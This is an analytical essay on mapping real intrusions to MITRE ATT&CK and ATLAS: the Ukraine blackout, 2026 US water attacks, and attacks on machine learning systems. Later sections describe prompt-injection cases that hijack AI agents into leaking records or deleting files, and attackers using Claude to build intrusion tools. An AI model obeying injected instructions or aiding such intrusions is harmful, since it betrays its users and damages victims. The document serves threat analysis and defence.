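The split is less necessary in the smaller domains. In mid-2026, MITRE listed 17 techniques under Defense Evasion for Android and 7 under Evasion for ICS, and users can read a column of seven without help. But the distinction would still make sense on a phone. MITRE's *Indicator Removal on Host* (2022) describes attackers who rename a file that security software looks for, which would be Stealth in Enterprise because the software keeps working.

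That technique's name has also diverged slightly between Enterprise and Mobile. MITRE shortened the Enterprise version to Indicator Removal in October 2022 so that it would suit cloud services as well as individual machines, but kept the longer name in Mobile.

Differences in tactics between domains are more of a problem when an attack crosses domains. Suppose an intruder disables the security software on a Windows computer that engineers use to program controllers. An analyst using Enterprise would record Defense Impairment, while one using ICS would probably record Evasion. Converting the Enterprise record to ICS is easy, because both new Enterprise tactics correspond to Evasion. To convert the ICS record to Enterprise, the analyst has to find out what the intruder did to the software.

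## Mapping incidents that span office networks and industrial equipment

Mapping an attack that starts with an email to an office worker and ends in a blackout requires both the Enterprise and ICS matrices. An analyst reads the published reports and decides which technique, if any, describes each of the attackers' actions. CISA first published a guide to this mapping in June 2021. A later edition added advice on ICS, analysts' biases and common mistakes, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA MITRE ATT&CK for ICS focuses on adversarial tactics, techniques*.

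### From a sentence to an entry

MITRE's *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack (C0028)* describes how attackers took accounts from a Windows domain controller, the server that manages a company's user accounts. They then used the accounts to enter the virtual private network (VPN) through which grid operators reached the control system.

The analyst splits this into two actions, stealing the accounts and logging in to the VPN, and assigns each to a domain. The theft took place on an ordinary Windows server, so it belongs to Enterprise. The login gave the attackers a way into the control system, so it belongs to ICS.

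The analyst identifies the tactic next, because knowing the attacker's purpose narrows the choice of technique. The login was Initial Access, and External Remote Services describes it well. The theft was Credential Access, but the sentence leaves out how the attackers took the accounts. OS Credential Dumping is likely, but choosing it would be a guess, so the analyst should record only the tactic.

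Finally, the analyst cites a source for each action and notes how certain that source is. For the login, MITRE cites a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. MITRE's Enterprise list for the attack includes two other ways of stealing passwords but not the theft from the domain controller.

Some actions fit both domains, such as an intruder taking over a Windows computer that shows the operators' screen. An analyst can record such an action under a technique from each matrix. Numbering each action helps keep readers from counting the two entries as two actions.

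### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to CyOTE (2025), a US programme that studies attacks on industrial systems. MITRE attributes the attack to the Russian group Sandworm Team.

In version 19 of ATT&CK, MITRE's entry for the *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack (C0028)* listed 20 ICS techniques and sub-techniques and another 17 from the Enterprise domain. Nearly all of them cite either Booz Allen Hamilton or *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information. The others cite articles by Charles McLellan and Andy Greenberg.

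The table below groups all 37 entries by action. MITRE's lists don't give tactics, so the tactics here follow from the purpose of each action:

| What the attackers did | Enterprise | ICS | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed Office documents containing malicious macros (small programs) | Initial Access: Spearphishing Attachment | – | E-ISAC |
| Installed the BlackEnergy malware when recipients let the macros run | Execution: Malicious File; Visual Basic | – | E-ISAC, Booz Allen |
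| Ran malware through legitimate Windows programs | Stealth: Process Injection; Rundll32 | – | Booz Allen |
| Lowered Windows' internet security settings | Defense Impairment: Disable or Modify Tools; also Modify Registry | – | Booz Allen |
| Deleted the program that had installed the malware | Stealth: File Deletion | – | Booz Allen |
| Brought in more tools | Command and Control: Ingress Tool Transfer | – | Booz Allen |
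| Recorded keystrokes and read passwords from network traffic | Credential Access: Keylogging; Network Sniffing | – | Booz Allen, E-ISAC, McLellan |
| Created accounts with broad permissions | Persistence: Domain Account | – | Booz Allen |
| Installed a backdoor for remote access | Persistence: External Remote Services | – | Booz Allen |
| Communicated with their own servers | Command and Control: Web Protocols | Command and Control: Commonly Used Port | Booz Allen |
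| Looked for other systems | Discovery: Remote System Discovery | Discovery: Remote System Discovery | McLellan, Booz Allen |
| Copied tools from machine to machine | Lateral Movement: Lateral Tool Transfer | Lateral Movement: Lateral Tool Transfer | Booz Allen |
| Used stolen accounts to gain permissions, keep their access and move around | Persistence, Privilege Escalation: Valid Accounts | Lateral Movement: Valid Accounts | E-ISAC, Booz Allen |
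| Set up a proxy inside the network | – | Command and Control: Connection Proxy | Booz Allen |
| Entered the operators' VPN | – | Initial Access: External Remote Services | Booz Allen |
| Opened breakers from the operators' screens | – | Lateral Movement: Remote Services; Execution: Graphical User Interface; Impair Process Control: Unauthorized Message (command); Impact: Manipulation of Control, Loss of Availability, Loss of Productivity and Revenue | E-ISAC, Booz Allen, Greenberg |
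| Overwrote the firmware of converters that link older equipment to the network | – | Inhibit Response Function: Modify Firmware, Block Communications, Block Operational Technology Message (commands and reports), Denial of Service; Impact: Denial of Control | E-ISAC, Booz Allen |
| Scheduled the backup power for data and telephone servers to shut down | – | Inhibit Response Function: Device Restart/Shutdown | E-ISAC, Booz Allen |
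| Flooded the power company's telephone lines | – | Inhibit Response Function: Denial of Service | E-ISAC |
| Disabled devices that operators needed for recovery | – | Impact: Denial of Control; Loss of Control | E-ISAC, Booz Allen |

The 37 entries describe about 20 actions. Opening the breakers and overwriting the converters' firmware have six ICS entries each, which together make up 12 of the 20 ICS entries. MITRE has a reason for each entry, since the six for the breakers separately cover how the attackers reached the controls, what they sent and what harm followed. But counting entries as if they were actions makes it look as though more of the attack took place in the control system than in the offices, whereas the table has 13 actions with an Enterprise entry and 11 with an ICS entry.

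The same error can occur within one domain. MITRE lists the change to Windows' internet settings under both Disable or Modify Tools and Modify Registry, and both entries cite the same report.

Matching technique names is not a reliable way to find the steps that fit both domains. External Remote Services is in both of MITRE's lists, but it refers to the backdoor in Enterprise and the VPN login in ICS. Web Protocols and Commonly Used Port have different names but probably describe the same connection to the attackers' servers.

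The move from the office network to the control system is easy to miss because MITRE splits it between two lists. It records the VPN login only under ICS, and the copying of tools between the two networks only under Enterprise. A team that reads only the list for its own side would see half of the most important step.

Blocking calls to a power company's customer service line slows its response to an outage, because customers' reports can help it work out where the power has failed. This is why the telephone attack appears in a matrix of industrial techniques, even though the line isn't used to control substations.

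SecurityWeek reports that researchers think the attackers caused the blackout by operating the system directly, and used KillDisk, the malware that disabled recovery devices, to make recovery harder. An analyst who mapped only the malware would therefore miss the blackout, along with steps such as the VPN login and the flooding of the telephone lines.

The evidence for the first step is weaker than the table suggests. Booz Allen Hamilton traced the attack to emails that employees of one distributor received in May 2014, more than a year and a half before the blackout. CyOTE says only that such emails "likely" gave the attackers their way in. MITRE's *2015 Ukraine Electric Power Attack* (2023) states as fact that phishing gave the attackers their first foothold in many systems, yet dates the campaign from December 2015. An analyst should record phishing as the likely way in, not as a confirmed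 one.

Of the 37 entries, 30 cite only one report each. The long list makes the attack look better documented than it is, and a mistake by Booz Allen Hamilton or E-ISAC could affect a dozen entries.

### US water utilities, 2026

In the July 2026 attacks on US water utilities, the intruders seem to have accessed the controllers directly. According to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), they remotely accessed internet-connected PLCs, changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July. Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* later put the number of states at a dozen or more, with over 30 municipal systems targeted in Minnesota alone.

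CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes the agency as saying that attackers commonly got in through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. Many of these PLCs had no firewall or gateway between them and the internet, as Paganini (2026) also notes in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*. None of these accounts mentions attackers going through an office network. The FBI and EPA advise victims to check workstations and HMIs in case the intruders moved further, but only as a precaution.

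"Commonly" leaves room for exceptions, but the typical attack needs only the ICS matrix:

| What FBI and EPA report | ICS tactic and technique |
|---|---|
| Attackers reached PLCs over the internet | Initial Access: Internet Accessible Device |
| They set new passwords | Inhibit Response Function: Change Credential |
| They changed the PLCs' network addresses | No obvious match |
| At least one organisation found altered PLC programs | Persistence: Modify Program |
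| Utilities lost monitoring and control | Impact: Loss of View; Loss of Control |
| Some had flooding or lost water pressure | Impact: Loss of Availability, or Damage to Property if the water ruined anything |

Loss of View and Loss of Control fit better than the milder "denial" techniques because some utilities could not just wait for the interference to stop. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* reports that utilities had to run their systems by hand for sustained periods. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities also told customers to boil their water.

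The table has no technique under Impair Process Control. A command that kept a pump running could explain the flooding, but the FBI and EPA don't report one. They say the effects depended partly on what each PLC did and whether the utility could switch to manual operation. A pump might also have failed because its controller could no longer receive readings from a distant tank after its address changed. Until somebody publishes the cause, adding either explanation would mean adding a step that no source reports. This is probably the most tempting error in mapping, and it misleads readers because the added step appears as well supported as the others in the table.

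Analysts can also make this error by borrowing steps from a similar campaign. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) covers attacks since March on PLCs from at least three manufacturers. Attackers copied the controllers' programs, changed them and falsified what operators saw. At one victim, they kept the program's normal functions but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits.

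It isn't clear that the same people were responsible for the late-July attacks. The FBI and EPA name no attacker, and the Rockwell models in their warning differ from those in the earlier advisory. The independent blogger cyberwarrior76 argues in *NO EXPLOIT REQUIRED* that the press has merged two campaigns. That argument alone would be weak evidence, but the differences between the official documents support keeping two records for now.

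However, suspicion of Iran is widespread. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reported in August that Iran-linked groups were the suspects. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) attributes a sustained campaign against exposed controllers in the US and UK to CyberAv3ngers, and describes the group's progress from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, reported new activity on 4 December.

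### An official mapping that used the wrong matrix

The FBI and CISA state that their advisory uses the Enterprise matrix, but two of the advisory's five techniques, Internet Accessible Device and Commonly Used Port, come from the ICS matrix. The agencies mapped the altered programs and false displays to the Enterprise technique Data Manipulation.

This choice leaves out the most dangerous part of the attack. FBI and CISA write that the changes disabled "critical shutdown and alarm logic", so equipment could become unsafe without any warning to its operators. That is a clear case of Inhibit Response Function, but nothing in the advisory's list of techniques represents it. A mapping based on the ICS matrix would look more like this:

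| What FBI and CISA report | Their technique | A closer ICS match |
|---|---|---|
| Copied PLC programs to the attackers' own servers | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel | Theft of Operational Information |
| Changed or deleted program logic | Data Manipulation | Modify Program |
| Falsified operators' displays | Data Manipulation | Manipulation of View |
| Disabled alarms | None | Alarm Suppression |
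| Disabled automatic shutdowns | None | Loss of Safety or Loss of Protection, depending on the function |

The omission matters because the FBI and CISA recommend that organisations test their defences against the techniques in the advisory. A utility that followed this advice literally would test whether it could detect altered data, but not whether anyone would notice if an alarm stopped working. One remaining Enterprise technique, Remote Access Tools, is a reasonable choice because in one case the attackers had installed remote-access software on a victim's modem, which is neither office equipment nor a controller.

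Version 20 of ATT&CK records these events. MITRE announced at least one new campaign entry for attacks on US water utilities, and ATT&CK's examples for Command Message include commands that CyberAv3ngers sent to PLCs in a 2026 campaign. The group's use of manufacturers' programming software matches the attacks that the FBI and CISA describe, but the example isn't enough to identify who carried out the attacks in late July.

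### A Mexican water utility, January 2026

An intruder thoroughly compromised the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area but apparently never got into the control system. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the attack as part of a larger operation in which an unknown attacker stole data from several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Dragos studied more than 350 files from the operation, most of them malicious scripts that AI models had written.

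The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. One program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules for tasks such as stealing passwords and moving between computers. Dragos notes that the methods were already public and that the attacker mainly gained speed.

The attacker, who had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, asked Claude to survey the utility's internal network. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the control system and the office network, and singled it out as a valuable target. The server had a web page protected by a single password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and passwords based on the victim, and tried them automatically, but none worked.

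Nearly all of this belongs in Enterprise. The survey maps to Discovery, and the password attempts to Brute Force under Credential Access. The analyst should record the attempts, because they happened and a defender could have detected them, but should mark them as unsuccessful. The gateway's role in the plant is also worth noting, because the record would otherwise look like routine password guessing against an office server.

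The failed login does not justify recording any ICS technique. Recording Initial Access would imply an entry that nobody has found, and recording Insecure Credentials would imply that a default password had worked. Dragos observed no further evidence that the control system was breached. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) summarises this as no access having been achieved, which is probably true but is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

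MITRE's announcement of version 20 mentions a campaign entry for "an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure". This description fits the whole operation but doesn't mention the water utility. The release also adds Enterprise techniques for attacks that use AI, so the attacker's use of Claude belongs under Enterprise as well.

Exposure is a likelier explanation than AI for why the US attacks caused physical disruption and the Mexican one did not. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* reports that attackers also used an AI-generated script against a device that played a key role in the US attacks. The US controllers were open to anyone on the internet, whereas the attacker in Monterrey had to get through the office network and then needed a password. The office network gave little protection once the intruder was inside, and a default password on the gateway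 might have changed the outcome.

### Testing products against Triton

Security teams often colour in the ATT&CK techniques that their products can detect, but a fully coloured row or column does not prove that their systems are protected, because attackers can carry out one technique in several ways. In Ukraine, attackers sent commands by taking over the operators' screens, while those in the 2026 campaign connected to PLCs from rented servers with the manufacturers' software. An alert for unfamiliar programs on an operator's workstation might miss both.

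A monitoring product also has to be installed in the right place. WaterISAC reports that the exposed equipment included modems installed by operators or suppliers, and that these may be undocumented and missed by routine scans. A product at the main treatment works would not detect an attacker who reached a distant pumping station through such a modem. The targets in July included organisations with mature cybersecurity programmes.

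In 2021, MITRE Engenuity, a foundation that MITRE set up to work with industry, tested products under more controlled conditions. Its first evaluation for ICS was based on the Triton attack on safety controllers. Five suppliers took part: Armis, Claroty, Dragos, Microsoft and Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry. Testers imitated the attack step by step, used ATT&CK to describe each step, and recorded what each product detected. MITRE Engenuity published the results without scores or a ranking.

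A buyer could tell from the results whether a product had detected a particular action and how much information it had given about it. The results were less useful for predicting how the product would perform in a working plant, where engineers also load programs and change settings for legitimate reasons. A product that raised an alert for every change might do well in the test but produce too many false alarms for daily use.

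Triton was also difficult to imitate faithfully, because its beginning and intended end are unknown. Anyone designing a test that runs from the first intrusion to physical damage has to invent those parts, which is legitimate as long as nobody later cites them as evidence of what the real attackers did. By 2021 Triton had been public for years, so the suppliers had had plenty of time to prepare for it.

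The evaluation was a useful test of the matrix because it gave five different products a common description of the same attack. It was poorly suited to finding gaps, because if testers plan their actions around existing techniques, every action will match one.

The evaluation also illustrates why analysts need more than the ICS matrix. Dragos' *MITRE ATT&CK for ICS*, a lookup page for the techniques used in the test, lists Enterprise techniques such as PowerShell and Remote Desktop Protocol beside industrial ones. This makes sense for attacks that pass through Windows computers, but the page labels all the techniques' identifiers as ICS identifiers. It also gives Unauthorized Command Message, whose number was T0855, the number for Change Operating Mode, T0858. Software that matched techniques by number would confuse switching a controller's mode with sending it an unauthorized command.

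## Applying the same method to machine learning systems

Office computers, phones and PLCs follow instructions that somebody wrote, whereas a machine learning system derives its behaviour from examples, such as millions of files that people have labelled harmless or malicious. This training produces a model. An attacker can sometimes make a model give a wrong answer by carefully choosing its input, without stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw.

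MITRE covers attacks on machine learning systems in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft released the matrix with MITRE and contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), attacks on commercial machine learning systems had increased notably over the previous four years. In a draft from the month before, MITRE (2020) described the aim as helping security analysts find their way around a new kind of threat by using a format like ATT&CK's. MITRE also warned that a rival who stole or reverse engineered a valuable AI system could replicate it at a fraction of the cost.

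The project became ATLAS in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. An early release described by MITRE (2022) had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. By August 2026 ATLAS had 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS* (2026).

### Fourteen copied tactics and two new ones

The July 2026 release of ATLAS, published by MITRE (2026) as version 2026.07, has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them link to a tactic in ATT&CK:

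| Enterprise, version 20 | ATLAS, July 2026 | What ATLAS changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Includes research on the victim's AI work |
| Resource Development | Resource Development | Includes datasets and models |
| – | AI Model Access | New |
| Initial Access | Initial Access | The target is an AI system, which may be in a phone or sensor |
| Execution | Execution | Includes malicious code inside model files |
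| Persistence | Persistence | Includes poisoned training data and altered models |
| Privilege Escalation | Privilege Escalation | Little |
| Stealth; Defense Impairment | Defense Evasion | One tactic, aimed at security software that uses AI |
| Credential Access | Credential Access | Little |
| Discovery | Discovery | Covers the victim's AI environment |
| Lateral Movement | Lateral Movement | Includes moves to training systems and AI agents |
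| Collection | Collection | Includes models and related files |
| – | AI Attack Staging | New |
| Command and Control | Command and Control | Covers compromised AI systems |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration | Includes information about the AI system |
| Impact | Impact | Includes eroding confidence in the AI system |

The ICS matrix kept only nine of Enterprise's tactic names, whereas ATLAS has all 14 that Enterprise used until April 2026. ATLAS still has Defense Evasion, but its link to ATT&CK now leads to Stealth because ATT&CK reused the old identifier. This mismatch does little harm, since ATLAS defines the tactic as avoiding detection, not breaking security tools.

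MITRE imported the 14 tactics directly from ATT&CK in the early release. The creation dates in the current data suggest that it later replaced them with versions written for AI. Ten of the replacements were created in January 2022, but Lateral Movement was not created until October 2025. Its definition mentions AI agents, which commonly have more permissions than an ordinary user's account. MITRE may therefore have waited until AI systems were connected to enough other software for an attacker to move between them.

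AI Model Access covers attempts to gain access to a model. The attacker might break into the computer that stores it, query it through a public interface, or use a product that contains it. Access can range from full knowledge of the model's internals to being in front of the camera that supplies its data. Anyone with an account can query a public chatbot, and that may be all the access an attacker needs, whereas ATT&CK normally treats access as something an attacker shouldn't have.

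AI Attack Staging means tailoring an attack to a particular model. An attacker may train a substitute model, called a proxy, to practise on, or poison the target by corrupting its training data. They may also craft adversarial data, which is input designed to cause a mistake. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

Neither tactic is a goal in itself, but the same is true of Initial Access and Resource Development. A bigger problem is that AI Attack Staging overlaps with other tactics. MITRE's definition of it includes poisoning a model, but when somebody flooded the malware-sharing site VirusTotal with altered ransomware samples, MITRE recorded the poisoning under Persistence.

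### Getting malware past Cylance

In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past Cylance's antivirus software, which used a model to judge whether a file was dangerous. MITRE records six steps:

| Step | ATLAS tactic | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Read Cylance's public talks and patent filings |
| 2 | AI Model Access | Used the product, to which they had access |
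| 3 | Discovery | Turned on detailed logging, which exposed how the model scored files |
| 4 | Resource Development | Worked out what raised or lowered a score, and found a second model that could overrule the first |
| 5 | AI Attack Staging | Combined features of known harmless files with malware |
| 6 | Defense Evasion | Got the malware past the detector |

Enterprise could describe the first and last steps reasonably well, but not how the researchers used a working product against itself. Discovery is an awkward label for the third step because in ATT&CK it usually means exploring a victim's network after getting in, and the researchers didn't have to break into anything to study the model.

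The researchers' method worked on malicious files in general, so an attacker could have prepared it once and used it against many customers. Those customers could not have noticed the first five steps. As with tracking a phone through SS7, most of the evidence is outside the victim's control.

The fourth and fifth steps also show how small the difference is between Resource Development and AI Attack Staging. Finding the weakness counts as Resource Development, and applying it to a file counts as AI Attack Staging.

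A fraud in China also involved deceiving a model, but for a different purpose. Two people bought identity details and face photos, turned the photos into videos, and played the videos to the facial recognition service of Shanghai's tax office. They then sent invoices from a fake company and collected $77 million. MITRE puts deceiving the model under Initial Access here, because the model controlled who could enter the tax system, but under Defense Evasion in the Cylance case. AI Model Access comes before Initial Access in this fraud, an odd order for a matrix, because the fraudsters had to reach the model before they could get past it.

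### Eighteen incidents and fifty exercises

By 31 July 2026, ATLAS had 68 case studies. MITRE labels 18 of them as incidents and 50 as exercises, in which researchers or a company's own testers demonstrated an attack or a weakness. The mix has changed little as the collection has grown:

| | Case studies | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2020 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Total in September 2025 | 33 | 10 | 30% |
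| Total in July 2026 | 68 | 18 | 26% |

These figures use the current labels, which may differ from the original ones. With four incidents in 2020, machine learning nearly met the first of MITRE's two criteria for excluding a subject, too little information about real attackers.

In nearly three-quarters of the case studies, nobody meant any harm, although CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. The systems were often real, including Google Translate and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

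MITRE does not always apply its two labels, incident and exercise, consistently. It classes a 2020 case at the facial recognition company Clearview AI as an incident, although the people who got into the company's code were security researchers. In January 2026 another researcher published a booby-trapped add-on for an AI assistant, and 16 people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. MITRE calls that an exercise, although the 16 people hadn't agreed to take part.

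Sorting the 18 incidents by what the attackers did gives a rough idea of what the real cases are about:

| What the attackers did or tried to do | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive, corrupt or copy a model, or get round its safeguards | 9 | The Shanghai tax fraud; Microsoft's chatbot Tay |
| Attack ordinary software, accounts or files around AI systems | 5 | Clearview AI; malware in models on the sharing site Hugging Face |
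| Use an AI service in an attack on somebody else | 2 | The malware LAMEHUG; the backdoor SesameOp |
| Work through an AI agent or its tools | 2 | Amazon Q; a fake email tool |

Many of the attacks on models were crude. One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California by wearing the same wig in his selfies as in the photos on his forged driving licences, and received at least $3.4 million. Other attackers got fake websites past one part of a phishing detector by editing companies' logos, although other parts still caught them. MITRE cites the paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* for the logo case. Gradients are the mathematics that researchers often use to calculate the smallest change that will fool a model, and few of the incidents needed anything that sophisticated.

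There are exceptions. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. This is close to the theft MITRE had worried about.

### How ATLAS labels its evidence

MITRE's release notes for September 2025 introduced a maturity label for each technique. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in research, *demonstrated* means it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and *realized* means attackers have used it in a real incident. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since helped add a filter for these labels, according to Cunningham (2026).

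This resembles FiGHT's system for 5G, but FiGHT also has a label for attacks that nobody has demonstrated. ATLAS instead divides successful research into two grades. The division is useful because an attack that succeeds against a small model in a laboratory may fail against a commercial product with other protections.

The labels reflect what MITRE has on record, not how difficult a technique is. ATLAS has separate entries for reading journals and conference papers, reading preprints (research papers not yet peer-reviewed), and reading technical blogs. It labels the preprint entry "demonstrated" and the other two "feasible". Attackers can read journals too, but presumably none of the case studies mentions them doing so.

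ATLAS has 18 incidents for 101 techniques, or about 0.18 per technique, compared with 0.13 campaigns per technique in ICS and 0.04 in Mobile. The comparison favors ATLAS, because an ATLAS incident can be a single suspicious file, which ATT&CK would count as software rather than a campaign.

The larger difference is in the amount of research. Testing an attack on a safety controller takes expensive equipment and a safe place to run it, while anyone with a browser can try to trick a chatbot. This helps explain why exercises dominate ATLAS, and their number is a poor guide to how often attackers do the same. A few sources also supply many of the exercises. One security blog, Embrace the Red, is the source of five of the 50.

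ATLAS is still clearer about its evidence than ATT&CK was when it expanded to cloud services, or than the Mobile matrix has been about techniques based on researchers' demonstrations.

### Attacks through AI agents

Most of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns AI agents. An agent is a program in which a model chooses what to do next and uses other software, called tools, to do it. The tools may let it read email, search a database or run commands. The usual way to attack an agent is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read. The model may follow them because it cannot reliably distinguish its own instructions from the text it is processing.

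In autumn 2025 MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add techniques for agents. An exercise by Zenity shows what several of them are for. Its researchers built a customer service agent that read incoming email, looked up the sender's history and forwarded the request to a consultant. Then they attacked it by email:

| What the researchers did | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|
| Got the agent to reveal its sources of information and its tools | Discover AI Agent Configuration |
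| Got it to retrieve private customer records | Data from AI Services |
| Got it to email the records to them | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The agent's email tool worked as intended throughout. MITRE renamed an older entry, LLM Plugin Compromise, to AI Agent Tool Invocation, which is a better description because the attacker doesn't have to compromise the tool. The exercise is weaker evidence of what would happen at a real company because Zenity built both the attack and the target, although it modelled the agent on one that the consulting firm McKinsey had built.

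In February 2026 MITRE investigated OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and added four exercises involving it (Sundar, 2026). One was the booby-trapped add-on. In another, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the internet, some without a login. Exposing them is much the same mistake as connecting a PLC directly to a cellular modem. In a third, an attacker could use instructions on a web page to plant lasting orders in the assistant and keep controlling it.

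The July 2026 release also sorts techniques by platform, including Predictive AI, Generative AI and Agentic AI. Its advice on protection is now more specific to agents. MITRE recommends limiting how many times an agent may call its tools, how many tasks it may run at once and how much it may spend.

The recent exercises mainly involve attackers planting instructions in an email or web page that an agent then follows, but this did not happen in any of the 18 real incidents. EchoLeak, one of the best-known examples, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email, even if nobody opened it. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence that attackers had used it.

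If a technique has been demonstrated but not seen in a real attack, attackers may have easier methods, or victims may not have noticed it. Using a stolen password leaves a record of a sign-in, but an agent that follows instructions in a malicious email acts through its own account and permissions, so the attack may be harder to spot. For now, companies that give agents access to sensitive data have good reason to prepare for techniques that have only been demonstrated, as operators of industrial equipment do.

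### AI techniques in ATT&CK version 20

ATT&CK has started to cover some of the same topics. In October 2026 MITRE announced "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques for Enterprise in version 20. The two terms seem to refer to attacks on AI and attacks that use it.

Version 20 can't have added many AI techniques to Enterprise. According to MITRE, Enterprise had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in version 19, nine fewer in total than in version 20. Rees also counts nine additions, including prompt injection, in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. Even if all nine concern AI, they make up little more than 1% of Enterprise.

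Prompt injection now seems to be in both ATLAS and ATT&CK, which is reasonable. Email assistants and coding agents have become ordinary parts of an office network, and a security team shouldn't need a second matrix to record an attack on one. But two entries for the same behaviour can diverge, as Mobile and Enterprise did after MITRE copied techniques between them. ATLAS already links many of its techniques to ATT&CK, and these links will matter more as the overlap grows.

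### Which catalogue should hold an attack

Whether an attack belongs in ATLAS or ATT&CK depends mainly on what a defender would have to watch or fix, which for an attack on a model is usually the model or its data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016 users flooded it with abuse until it became abusive too, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. Nobody stole an account or ran malicious code, so few techniques in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix apply, but the attack can be described using ATLAS.

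An attack that only uses a model as a tool belongs in ATT&CK. The LAMEHUG malware, which Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025, arrived in a phishing email and used a language model to write the commands it ran on the victim's computer. It was built to collect files and send them out. Ukraine attributed it to APT28, the group from the LSASS Memory example. A defender needs to know about the phishing, the file theft and the unexpected traffic to an AI service, all of which happen on an ordinary network.

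MITRE put LAMEHUG in ATLAS anyway, along with SesameOp. SesameOp's operators passed commands and stolen data through an OpenAI service, much as other attackers use an ordinary website. ATLAS lists that service as the target, but the victim was the organisation being spied on. These cases help readers who follow AI threats in general, but they make ATLAS appear to contain more evidence of attacks on AI than it does.

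Describing an attack through an agent's tools often requires both catalogues. In Zenity's exercise, ATLAS covers how an email took control of the agent, while ATT&CK can describe the theft of customer records. The Ukrainian blackout posed the same problem, with MITRE's two lists each holding half of the crucial step. An analyst should therefore keep the steps in one numbered record and take techniques from either catalogue.

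The two real incidents involving agents can be described with less of ATLAS than this suggests. In September 2025 someone published a fake version of an email tool for AI agents, waited until it was popular, and then released an update that sent the attacker a copy of every email. The attack worked through the malicious tool and didn't involve deceiving the model. ATT&CK already covers tampered software and stolen email.

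The attack on Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, is harder to describe with ATT&CK. In July 2025 an attacker used a badly restricted access token to add code to an extension for the assistant. The code was meant to start an agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but an error stopped it from running. ATT&CK can describe the token, the tampered update and the intended destruction. It would not capture that the destructive part was a paragraph of plain English, which a scanner looking for malicious code might well miss.

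### Whether the template fits

One argument for applying ATT&CK's method to machine learning is that attacks on models often occur alongside conventional intrusions. In one exercise, Microsoft's testers disrupted a service on the company's own cloud by using a valid account, stealing data and trying to fool a model. MITRE's testers used a similar combination against a face identification service. CyberDefenders says that ATT&CK covers how an attacker reaches the model and ATLAS covers the attack on it. However, the Cylance researchers and Tay's users didn't need a conventional intrusion to reach their targets.

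The same side argues that attacks that use AI differ little from earlier ones except in speed. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) observes that MITRE classifies behaviour, not tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the actions stay the same. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research published around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 reached a similar conclusion.

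Anthropic disagrees in part. It mapped the activity of 832 accounts that it had banned from using Claude. Their users had used AI for all 14 tactics that Enterprise had at the time and, by Anthropic's count, 482 sub-techniques. Enterprise had only 475 sub-techniques in April 2026, so that figure probably includes some techniques. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to map, so the sample doesn't represent all misuse.

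So far this supports the template, since ATT&CK already had names for the attackers' actions. It was harder to tell the most dangerous attackers from the rest. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored spying operation in which Claude Code, its coding agent, tried to break into targets around the world with little human help. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) counts 30 techniques across 13 tactics in that operation, about the same number as for many medium-risk attackers. ATT&CK had no technique for using AI to run the steps of an attack in sequence, decide what to do next or proceed without a person.

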